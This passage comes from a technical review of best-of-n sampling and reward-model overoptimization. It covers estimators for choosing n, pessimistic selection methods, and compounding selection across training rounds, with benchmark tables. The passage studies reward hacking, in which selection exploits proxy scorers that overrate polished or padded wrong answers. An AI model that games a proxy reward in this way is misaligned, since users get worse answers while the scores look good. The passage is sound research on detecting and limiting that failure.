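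The method first samples extra answers to each logged prompt and uses them to estimate the logged answer's percentile u. These extra answers don't need true rewards. Best-of-n would return the logged answer about $n u^{n-1}$ times as often as the reference model does, so the method weights the logged reward by this ratio. An answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.9 for n = 10 but 0.003 for n = 100, because best-of-100 would almost never pick it.

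Weighted rewards alone give a noisy estimate, so the method adds a model that predicts true reward. With m logged prompts, the estimate is

$$\hat V_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\hat v_{i,n} + n u_i^{n-1}\,(y_i-\hat\mu_i)\right].$$

Here $\hat v_{i,n}$ is the predicted reward of the answer that best-of-n would choose for prompt i, and $y_i$ and $\hat\mu_i$ are the logged answer's actual and predicted rewards. If the predictor overestimates the rewards of high-scoring answers, the second term is negative on average and corrects for this. The estimate is right on average even with a bad predictor, but a good one makes it more precise.

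Choosing the n with the highest estimate is risky because selecting among noisy estimates is subject to the winner's curse too. A safer rule is to calculate a lower confidence bound on each n's improvement over a single answer, with the bounds set low enough to hold for all candidate values at once, and then choose the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, 95% bounds should lead to a choice worse than n = 1 at most 5% of the time.

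Schweisthal and colleagues tested both rules on GSM8K, with 3,973 logged prompts and values of n up to 256. They repeated the procedure 100 times for each pair of models and measured accuracy on separate questions. The table shows the average change in percentage points, with the share of repetitions that did worse than a single answer in parentheses:

| Language model and scorer | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
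|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | +4.5 (0%) | +4.0 (0%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.1 (53%) | −0.1 (12%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −0.8 (73%) | −0.2 (14%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | +22.9 (0%) | +20.6 (0%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | +15.1 (0%) | +14.1 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | +2.9 (0%) | +2.2 (0%) |

The confidence bound prevented most of the harmful choices and lost little of the gain where selection worked. But the harm rates were still 12% and 14%, well above the intended 5%. At n = 256, few logged answers rank high enough to count, so the 3,973 prompts provided about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, and the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time.

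The loss occurs because weighting the m logged answers by $n u^{n-1}$ reduces their effective number to $m(2n-1)/n^2$, or roughly 2m/n. At n = 256, a developer would need about 128,000 logged answers to have the equivalent of 1,000. Using weighted rewards without the predictor cut the harm rate to 1% or less, but the gain for Llama with Skywork fell from 14.1 to 8.9 points.

### When a calibration stops being valid

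All these methods need some source of true reward. For this, Khalaf and colleagues suggest a language-model judge or a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. This is practical, but it tunes n to a second proxy instead of the true reward. If the two scorers share a bias, the recommended n can be too large.

The calibration that Khalaf and colleagues describe as a one-time step may need repeating, as the first GSM8K comparison shows. A developer who chose best-of-256 for Gemma with OASST and then switched to Qwen3.5-4B would go from a gain of 4.2 points to a loss of 1.5, with the same scorer and the same kind of question. Changing the scorer to Skywork would make 256 draws worthwhile again. Such changes can't be detected from the proxy reward. The confidence bound doesn't help either, because it holds only if future prompts and answers resemble the logged ones.

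Logs from normal use could keep the calibration current, but the method of Schweisthal and colleagues needs answers drawn directly from the reference model. Once a system serves best-of-n answers, users give feedback only on answers the scorer picked. The operator would have to keep serving single, unselected answers to a small share of users, or pay people to grade some unselected answers.

### A different n for each prompt

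Even a current calibration can be wrong for most prompts if it averages over them. Suppose true reward peaks at the 75th percentile of proxy score for half of the prompts and at the 99th for the other half. The table uses curves of the same form as in the HedgeTune example, $u^3(1-u)$ and $u^{99}(1-u)$, again scaled to peak at 1:

| n | Prompts that peak at the 75th percentile | Prompts that peak at the 99th percentile | Average |
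|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 70 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 4 for the first half, 100 for the second | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The best shared settings, near n = 5 and n = 70, are equally good on average, but each fails on half of the prompts. Either one would satisfy a guarantee of no harm on average.

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) varies n by prompt. The method spends a small part of the sampling budget on every prompt to estimate the distribution of its reward-model scores, then divides the rest based on those estimates. It did better than giving every prompt the same n in tests on batches of prompts from three datasets, with 12 pairings of a language model and a reward model. It also remained competitive with an equal split of a 20% larger budget.

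But AdaBoN adapts to the proxy reward, so it saves computation without protecting against overoptimization. A prompt whose scores vary widely because the scorer is erratic can look like one where more draws would help. Stopping when the best score levels off would have the same weakness.

To choose n for each prompt by true reward, a developer would have to predict the n at which that prompt's true reward peaks. Schweisthal and colleagues suggest that their per-prompt estimates could help a model learn to predict this, but leave it to future work. A developer could instead group prompts by type and calibrate each group separately, but each group would have less data. Splitting 4,000 logged answers among ten groups leaves the equivalent of about eight answers per group for judging n = 100.

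## Penalizing answers the scorer may have misjudged

Drawing fewer answers or softening the choice among them leaves the ranking unchanged, so an overrated answer keeps its place at the top. A system can instead lower the scores that are most likely to be wrong. Reinforcement learning uses this idea, called *pessimism*, when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't try an action to see how good it is. In best-of-n, it means ranking answers by

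$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\alpha(y),$$

where α(y) measures how uncertain the scorer's estimate is and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example about stale bread, the polished wrong answer scores 2.1 and the correct one 1.6. If their uncertainties are 1.0 and 0.2, the correct answer comes out ahead for any λ above 0.625. The hard part is measuring α, because a reward model returns a single number with no indication of doubt.

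### Disagreement between reward models

An early approach was to train several reward models and treat disagreement between their scores as uncertainty. The system can rank answers by the lowest score from any of the models, or by their average score minus a multiple of the spread. In 2023 Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles help mitigate overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce it without eliminating it. If all the models overrate the same answer, their scores agree and the answer isn't penalized.

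Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyze how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose m scorers choose between a correct and a wrong answer. Each scorer's margin in favor of the correct answer is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the margins of any two scorers have correlation η. The average margin has mean 1 and variance σ²(1 + η(m − 1))/m, so the ensemble is right with probability

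$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 1, this gives:

| Scorers | No correlation | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 98.6% | 92% |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding more scorers doesn't get much past 92%. Best-of-n can do worse than these figures suggest because harder selection favors the errors that all the scorers share, as it does with a panel of judges.

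### The best any selection rule can do

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a system must lose when it has only an imperfect scorer. They measure the loss as *regret*, which is the average true reward of some better model minus that of the selecting system on the same prompt. Their bounds depend on the scorer's average squared error and on a coverage coefficient:

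$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\right], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Here π* is the better model, and a larger C means worse coverage. If the reference model is right one time in 16, and the better model gives the same correct answers but no wrong ones, C is 16.

For any selection rule and any achievable C of at least 16, there is provably a case with regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. To illustrate, suppose the reference model's answers fall into C equally likely groups and the scorer gives every answer the same score, but answers in one group are better than their score by $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. The average squared error is then exactly ε². A model that always answers from that group gains $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, but the scores don't identify the group for the selecting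 system. For C = 16 and ε = 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the system falls about 0.04 short of that model, and drawing more answers doesn't help.

### Where best-of-n falls short

The squared error also limits how far a scorer can mislead a selection rule π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left|\hat r-r^*\right| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left|\hat r-r^*\right|\right] \le \sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon^2},$$

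where $C_\pi$ is the coefficient of the rule itself. For best-of-n it is the integral of $(n u^{n-1})^2$, which equals n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. With ε = 0.01, the average proxy reward can overstate the true reward by at most 0.07 at n = 100, but by as much as 0.71 at n = 10,000.

Losses nearly this large can occur. Suppose the scorer overrates one answer in n by $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, just enough to rank it above the others, which are all equally good. Best-of-n returns an overrated answer 63% of the time, so the average loss is 0.06 at n = 100 and 0.63 at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, up to logarithmic factors. The bad case differs for each n, so the theorem doesn't imply that every scorer eventually makes best-of-n worse as n grows.

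At small n, best-of-n may fail to draw an answer as good as the better model's. The regret from this shrinks roughly like C/n as n increases, while the regret from scoring errors grows like $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. Even with the best n, the worst-case regret is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, compared with ε for the best possible rule. Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.001 when ε = 0.001.

The gap nearly disappears if the largest ratio of the better model's probabilities to the reference model's is about the same as the average ratio C. This holds for questions with right and wrong answers, since the better model in the earlier example makes every correct answer 16 times as likely. When answers vary in quality by degrees, the largest ratio can be far above the average.

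### Selection by rejection sampling

Best-of-n uses one number both to find good answers and to limit how strongly it selects for high scores. *InferenceTimePessimism*, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, uses N to set the amount of computation and a separate number, β, to set the degree of caution.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the weights $w(y)=\max\{0,\ (\hat r(y)-c)/\beta\}$ average 1.
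3. Go through a second set of N answers. Reject those that score below c, and accept each of the others with probability $(\hat r(y)-c)/(R-c)$, where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more random draw if there is none.

For the four bread answers and β = 1, the cutoff is 0.2. Choosing among the four in proportion to their weights would return the vague answer 17.5% of the time, the correct one 35% and the polished wrong one 47.5%. The expected true reward is 5.6, compared with 5.0 for a random choice and 3.0 for best-of-4. As with soft best-of-n, the polished wrong answer is the most likely choice.

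The pessimism is in the distribution that these weights approximate, which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(C_\pi - 1).$$

The second term is β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. Since the true reward can fall short of the proxy reward by at most $\sqrt{C_\pi\varepsilon^2}$, penalizing $C_\pi$ limits the possible overestimate. A KL penalty limits the overestimate less directly, and for some problems no strength of KL penalty gives the best possible guarantee. It can also take far more computation. With R/β = 10, rejection sampling from the KL penalty's exponentially tilted distribution can need around 22,000 draws, while the chi-squared version needs on the order of ten, times a logarithmic factor.

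For any β and any large enough N, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting β to $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes all three terms equal to $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. For C = 16 and ε = 0.01, with scores from 0 to 1, this takes roughly 400 draws times a logarithmic factor. An operator usually knows neither C nor ε, so β still needs tuning.

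This guarantee does not get worse as N grows, but performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. In the experiments, accuracy dipped slightly for some small values of β. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which returned the best-of-n answer whenever it rejected every candidate, as happens more often when β is small.

### Results with weak and strong scorers

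Huang and colleagues compared the algorithm with best-of-8,192. The table shows results on GSM8K for the weakest and strongest of four reward models, as relative changes in accuracy from a single answer:

| Reference model | Best-of-8,192, OASST | InferenceTimePessimism, OASST | Best-of-8,192, ArmoRM | InferenceTimePessimism, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
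| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak scorer, pessimism turned every loss into a gain, though the gains for the two Phi models are within the margin of error. With the strong scorer, it reduced the gains, most clearly for Mistral-7B. In a plot of ArmoRM's scores for one GSM8K prompt, the highest-scoring wrong answer was below the highest-scoring right one. On such a prompt, drawing more answers is safe, and pessimism only makes it harder to select the right one. Results on the harder MATH problems followed a similar pattern for Mistral-7B. With OASST, best-of-n lowered the model's accuracy by 20% and pessimism raised it by 10%, while either method roughly doubled it with ArmoRM.

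The comparison favors the new algorithm because the researchers chose the best β for each pairing but kept n at 8,192. They acknowledge that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well. They also tried 128 open-ended chatbot prompts, where their theory predicts a larger advantage, but the results were too noisy to tell the methods apart.

### Judging by win rate instead

Sriraman and Block object to the measures of both error and success. Multiplying every score by ten changes none of best-of-n's choices but can greatly increase the squared error. They instead use the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, how often the scorer and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better. A pair counts as half an error if either the scorer or the true reward, but not both, rates the two answers equally. They measure success by the win rate against the reference model.

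Suppose a selection rule makes no answer more than M times as probable as before. Comparisons on which the scorer is wrong then become at most M times as common, so the true win rate is within $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ of the win rate by the scorer's own ranking. For best-of-n, M is n. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n's regret is at most of order

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}} + \sum_y \max\left\{0,\ \pi^*(y)-M'\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right\}, \qquad M' = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

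The sum is the part of the better model's probability that n draws can't reproduce. With a well-chosen n, the rule's worst-case guarantee is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

The first term still grows with n, so the guarantee allows overoptimization. Their variant draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M by score. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which they derive by penalizing any probability above M times the reference model's. Its regret from scoring errors depends on M alone, and a larger N only makes the cutoff more precise.

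For example, if $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 0.1% and M is 16, the variant wins about 97% of comparisons by the scorer's ranking and at least 95% by true reward, even when N is 1,000 or more. For ordinary best-of-1,000, $n\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. But few reward models have an error rate as low as 0.1%. If the scorer is wrong on 10% of pairs, even M = 4 guarantees a win rate of only 47.5%, which is below the 50% expected from a random answer. "Optimal" means that no other rule has a substantially better guarantee, but that guarantee may still be poor.

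The bounds also get worse if another model supplies the opposing answers. The error from using a finite N then shrinks like $\sqrt{M/N}$ instead of 1/N. For M = 16 and N = 1,000, that is 0.13 instead of 0.001. Sriraman and Block, who report no experiments, expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more popular where operators can choose n well, since the variant also requires choosing M.

Their result is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, because average reward and win rate can rank systems differently. Suppose one system always returns answers of quality 7 out of 10, and another returns quality 8 in 85% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second wins 85% of comparisons but has a lower average, 6.8. The worst cases that Huang and colleagues construct depend on rare answers with very different rewards, and such rare answers have little effect on the win rate. The two error measures also differ,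 since adding a little noise to the scores of nearly tied answers barely changes the squared error but reverses many comparisons.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy. Average reward and win rate then agree, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal. For other answers, average reward is the better measure if a terrible answer does much more harm than a mediocre one, as with medical advice. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not ensure a small loss of average reward, so their guarantee offers no protection by that measure. They also show that InferenceTimePessimism can have a far worse win rate than their variant, whatever the value of β.

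### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Neither algorithm identifies which scores are unreliable. The *caution* method in *From Curiosity to Caution* tries to, and assumes that reward models make their worst mistakes on unusual answers. A small second network, the predictor, learns to predict the output of one of the reward model's internal layers from the text of an answer. It trains only on ordinary answers from the reference model, so its predictions should be accurate only for familiar answers. The method uses the squared prediction error as α(y) in the pessimistic score. Training needs prompts but no human labels, and calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the answer.

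The researchers tested this with Llama-3.2-3B and the OASST reward model, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

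The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K without lowering the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, leaving out the reward model worked best, so the method there was replacing the reward model with a preference for typical answers more than correcting it.

One wrong GSM8K solution ranked first of 1,000 by reward-model score, but the penalty dropped it to 996th. The penalty also raised a correct solution to another problem from 976th to first. The wrong solution was long and ignored the required format for the final answer, while the correct one was short and followed it. The predictor may therefore have partly learned to recognize the answer format, which a simple program could check.

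At the same penalty strength, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's layer and 74.9% when it learned to reproduce a random network. More powerful predictors reproduced the layer more accurately but did slightly worse, because they could also reproduce it for unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that the method beats best-of-n, but only in a simplified linear model with strong assumptions.

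Regularized best-of-n, which Jinnai and colleagues proposed in 2024, also favors typical answers. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the main version gives a bonus to answers close to the reference model's other answers, much as a majority vote favors common ones. A simpler version adds the answer's log-probability under the reference model, which can favor short answers because each extra word lowers the total.

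The main version compares every pair of answers (130,816 pairs for n = 512), which *From Curiosity to Caution* calls impractical even for moderate n. That seems too strong if the system can summarize each answer once as a list of numbers, because comparing two lists is much faster than generating an answer.

### Adapting the penalty to each prompt

The right amount of pessimism varies by prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set it according to the highest proxy rewards, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. They call a prompt heavy-tailed if many answers score close to 1. (This concerns the scores, whereas the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier concern the scorer's mistakes.) The method takes the K + 1 highest scores, in descending order, and calculates

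$$\hat\kappa = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}, \qquad a = 1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

It then picks an answer with probability proportional to $\left[1+(a-1)\,\hat r/\lambda\right]^{1/(a-1)}$. As a approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weighting of soft best-of-n, and at a = 2 it is linear in the score. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is 148 times as likely as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear one.

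With K = 2 and κ₀ = 0.1, if the three highest scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, a is 1.91 and the choice is nearly linear. If they are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, a is 1.44 and the system selects more aggressively. The reasoning is that aggressive selection gains little when many answers already score near the maximum, but may be the only way to pick out a rare good answer.

In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and chatbot prompts with up to 1,024 answers, the method reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the later decline of ordinary and soft best-of-n. The comparison may understate InferenceTimePessimism's performance. The formula Hsu and colleagues give for it has no cutoff, so an answer that scores 1 is never more than twice as likely as one that scores 0.5. The original algorithm can concentrate on the top scores when β is small.

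Like AdaBoN, Best-of-Tails adapts only to the proxy reward, so it can't distinguish deserved high scores from undeserved ones. Hsu and colleagues add that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

### Learning how much to trust each scorer

Wang and colleagues' method, SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), uses known correct answers to decide how much to trust each scorer. The scorers can be reward models or other language models, whose score is the log-probability they give to the answer. With candidates from language model $p_1$, the combined score is

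$$(\omega_1-1)\log p_1(y) + \sum_{i=2}^{m}\omega_i\,s_i(y).$$

The method adjusts the weights ω by gradient ascent to maximize true reward on a small calibration set. It then samples an answer by softmax or takes the one with the highest combined score. The method extends HedgeTune, which tunes a single selection strength.

The method can give the scorer's preference a negative weight, counting it as evidence against an answer. In a test on illustrated science questions, the researchers used an artificial scorer with adjustable accuracy. The method learned a negative weight when the scorer's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing. This only works if the scorer is wrong in a consistent way and the pattern shows up in the calibration set.

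On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues combined four small language models, using 200 questions for calibration and 1,119 for testing. The table shows accuracy averaged over n from 20 to 200:

| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Strongest best-of-n baseline | SLOP, highest combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
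| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration improved on the best baseline by one to three points, except for the strongest model. Much of the gain for the weakest models came from using a stronger model to choose among their answers. For Gemma's answers, Phi-3.5-mini had a weight of 33.9, more than three times that of any other model. A single answer from Phi-3.5-mini was also more accurate than any selection from the other three models' answers. Calculating the weights from the scorers' reliability and correlations, without gradient ascent, worked nearly as well for Qwen3 (76.2%) but brought no gain for Gemma (43.4%).

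### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Extra cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model ensemble | Several reward models | Nothing if members share errors | One scoring pass per member | Errors that all members share |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A well-chosen β | Nearly the smallest possible regret in average reward, at any large N | More draws than well-tuned best-of-n | High scores for common wrong answers |
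| Random pick from the top 1/M | A well-chosen M | Nearly the best possible win rate, at any large N | More than M draws | Flaws shared by most top-scoring answers |
| Caution | Prompts, a predictor network and a penalty strength | Improvement over best-of-n in a simplified linear model | About one more scoring pass | Familiar-looking mistakes; it may also reject unusual good answers |
| Regularized best-of-n | A similarity measure or log-probabilities | No substantial improvement on best-of-n's guarantees, according to Sriraman and Block | Comparisons between all pairs, in the main version | Mistakes that most samples repeat |
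| Best-of-Tails | About 50 or more answers per prompt, and settings for λ, K and κ₀ | Approximate regret bounds under an assumed score distribution | Very little | Undeserved high scores |
| SLOP | Several scorers and a calibration set with true rewards | Closeness to a target distribution, but not higher true reward | Every scorer rates every answer | Shared errors and errors missing from the calibration set |

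Common mistakes are the hardest to penalize. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to the bread question wrongly give dry air as the cause, and the reward model ranks all of them above the rest. The caution predictor was trained on many similar answers, so it penalizes these only slightly, and a bonus for typical answers may favor them. SLOP could learn to put more weight on a scorer that gives the mistake a low score, but only if the pool contains such a scorer and the calibration set includes questions on which that scorer does better than the others.

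## How selection adds up across training and use

The limits described so far apply to one selection step and are measured relative to the model that supplies the candidates. Developers often train that model on answers chosen in an earlier selection step, so a small n at test time can add to a lot of earlier selection.

### Three rounds of best-of-10

Suppose a developer trains a model to reproduce the outputs of best-of-n exactly, then applies best-of-m to the new model with the same scorer. Let u be a score percentile among the original model's answers. One answer from the new model falls below u with probability $u^n$, so the best of m falls below u with probability

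$$(u^n)^m = u^{nm}.$$

This is the formula for best-of-nm from the original model. Two rounds of best-of-n therefore equal best-of-n², and r rounds equal best-of-$n^r$. The table applies this to the earlier example in which one answer in 1,000 is bad but always scores highest:

| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent selection from the original model | KL from the previous round's model | KL from the original model | Chance of a bad answer | Expected true reward |
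|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-10 | 1.4 nats | 1.4 nats | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 2 | Best-of-100 | 1.4 nats | 3.6 nats | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 3 | Best-of-1,000 | 1.4 nats | 5.9 nats | 63% | −0.7 |

A cap of n = 10 is safe only for the first round, even though true reward for this scorer peaks at around n = 70. By the third round, even best-of-2 would lower true reward, from 2.0 to 1.7. The problem also doesn't show up in the sum of each round's KL divergence, which is 4.2 nats (three rounds of 1.4), while the actual distance is 5.9 nats. The limit on how much selection can raise a rare answer's probability also multiplies, from 10 times the original probability after one round to 1,000 times after three.

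Repeated training also removes a practical limit on selection. Best-of-1,000 in one step takes 1,000 draws for every request, which few operators would pay for. Three rounds of best-of-10 training take ten draws per training prompt in each round, and afterward the model needs only one draw per request. Five rounds would take the model past 10 nats of KL divergence from the original.

*Self-consuming* training, in which a model retrains on its own selected outputs, has the same tendency when people select the outputs with some randomness. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that the expected reward rises, its variance vanishes, and the outputs converge on those with the highest reward. This convergence is desirable only if the reward guiding the selection is the true one.

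Mixing in other data slows the process. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) describes data from a fixed reference distribution as a regularizer. If half of each round's training data came from the original model, three rounds of best-of-10 would make a very rare, top-scoring answer about 140 times as common, compared with 1,000 times without mixing.

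### Winners as training data

The simplest way to train on selected answers is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the model to imitate it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open models, describes five successive versions of its chat model. Up to the fourth, Meta used only this method. After that, it followed rejection-sampling fine-tuning with reinforcement learning before sampling again. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the candidates, and the smaller models were trained on the selected answers. A smaller model could therefore learn to give answers it would almost never have written itself.

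The Manning edition of the RLHF Book notes that developers can use rejection sampling after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that best-of-n works with almost any model, so an operator can then add it to the finished model.

Newer methods try to reproduce the whole distribution of best-of-n's outputs, which researchers call *distilling* best-of-n. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines two training signals. One raises the probability of the winning answers, but alone it can leave the model's outputs too spread out. The other rewards the new model's own answers by the logarithm of their percentile, but alone it can narrow the outputs too far.

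The practical version repeatedly distills best-of-2 from an "anchor," a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions. For each prompt, it draws one answer from the current model and two from the anchor. The current model's answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. An answer at the anchor's median scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4, or log 0.5, which is exactly the logarithm of its percentile. At other percentiles, the expected reward only roughly matches that logarithm.

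Because the anchor keeps moving, the developer never has to choose a final n. In a summarization test, the proxy reward leveled off for models trained to copy best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 directly, but kept rising with repeated distillation of best-of-2 or best-of-4. Sessa and colleagues present this as an advantage. But with a moving anchor, only the end of training limits total selection, and their curves don't include a gold score that could show when to stop. Google used the method for several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

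### What the copies miss

Distilled models usually perform worse than real best-of-n. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best-of-100 on summaries of Reddit posts, then graded the results with a larger reward model that was not used in training. Real best-of-100 had the highest win rate and average reward at every sampling temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), and their method came closest to it. For one post, the original model's summary scored 3.08, the distilled model's 6.79, and the real best-of-n winner 9.18.

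BoNBoN, Gui and colleagues' distillation method, learns from both the best and the worst of n answers. In the same test, it was competitive at low temperatures, but its performance dropped sharply at higher ones, where its average reward was close to or below the original model's. In a separate test on movie reviews, plain fine-tuning on the best answers gained too little reward for how far it moved the model from the original.

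One difficulty is that training has to estimate each answer's percentile from a limited number of samples. For n = 100, mistaking an answer at the 99th percentile for one at the 98th cuts its weight by 63%. Beirami and colleagues point out that the best-of-n formula extends to values of n that aren't whole numbers, so the target can be flexible.

With these shortfalls, $n^r$ will often overstate how far several rounds of real training move a model toward high scores, but the shortfalls don't make the copy safer. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so the copy loses best-of-n's limit on rare answers. It may also behave differently on prompts unlike those in its training set.

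### New scorers between rounds

The $n^r$ calculation assumes that the scorer never changes, but developers can collect new human comparisons of the current model's answers and train a new reward model on them before each round. Selection makes the old scorer's mistakes easier to find. In the one-in-1,000 example, 1,000 comparisons of the original model's answers would contain about two bad answers. After two rounds of best-of-10, the same number of comparisons would contain about 190. If the new scorer ranked those answers correctly and still measured the others exactly, the third round would raise true reward to about 3.2 instead of lowering it to −0.7.

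Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning by assuming that d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across rounds and that their two coefficients stay the same. Each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k and contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$ to the gold score. The total is

$$R = d\left(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\right),$$

so refreshing the scorer adds βd log k. It doesn't help with the ordinary noise that lowers α. By this formula, the highest achievable gold score is proportional to the number of rounds, which can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

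Few experiments have measured true quality over several rounds. The most thorough is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), who call it the first systematic study of the question. They ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a 410-million-parameter model. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy on the labels. Most settings had eight repetitions.

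In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. When each round restarted from the original model, the fourth round's gold score stayed positive even at large distances. Training the proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training it on only the newest comparisons also did much better than the first round, so the gain didn't come just from having more data. But improvements shrank after three rounds, much sooner than the formula implies, and some overoptimization remained after four.

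Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice, because it keeps the improved scorer and discards the accumulated selection. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the distance from the original model compounded. The model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with new scorers. Averaging the weights of the previous model and its own starting point led to steady improvement, but it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most. A new scorer is therefore more useful for preventing overoptimization than for reversing it.

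These results come from a small model, reinforcement learning and a gold reward model. They don't measure what people would think of the answers, or what happens when repeated best-of-n distillation is followed by best-of-n at test time. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers more reassuring but weaker evidence. It reports no consistent sign of reward hacking after repeated training with one reward model, based on largely stable scores on mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness benchmarks. Those benchmarks would reveal a broad loss of ability but could miss answers becoming padded or more flattering.

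### Training a model to be selected from

If a developer knows that an operator will use best-of-n, they can train the model for it. A model that tries several approaches may fail more often per draw than one that always gives its single best guess, but still succeed more often overall, because repeating the same guess wastes the extra draws.

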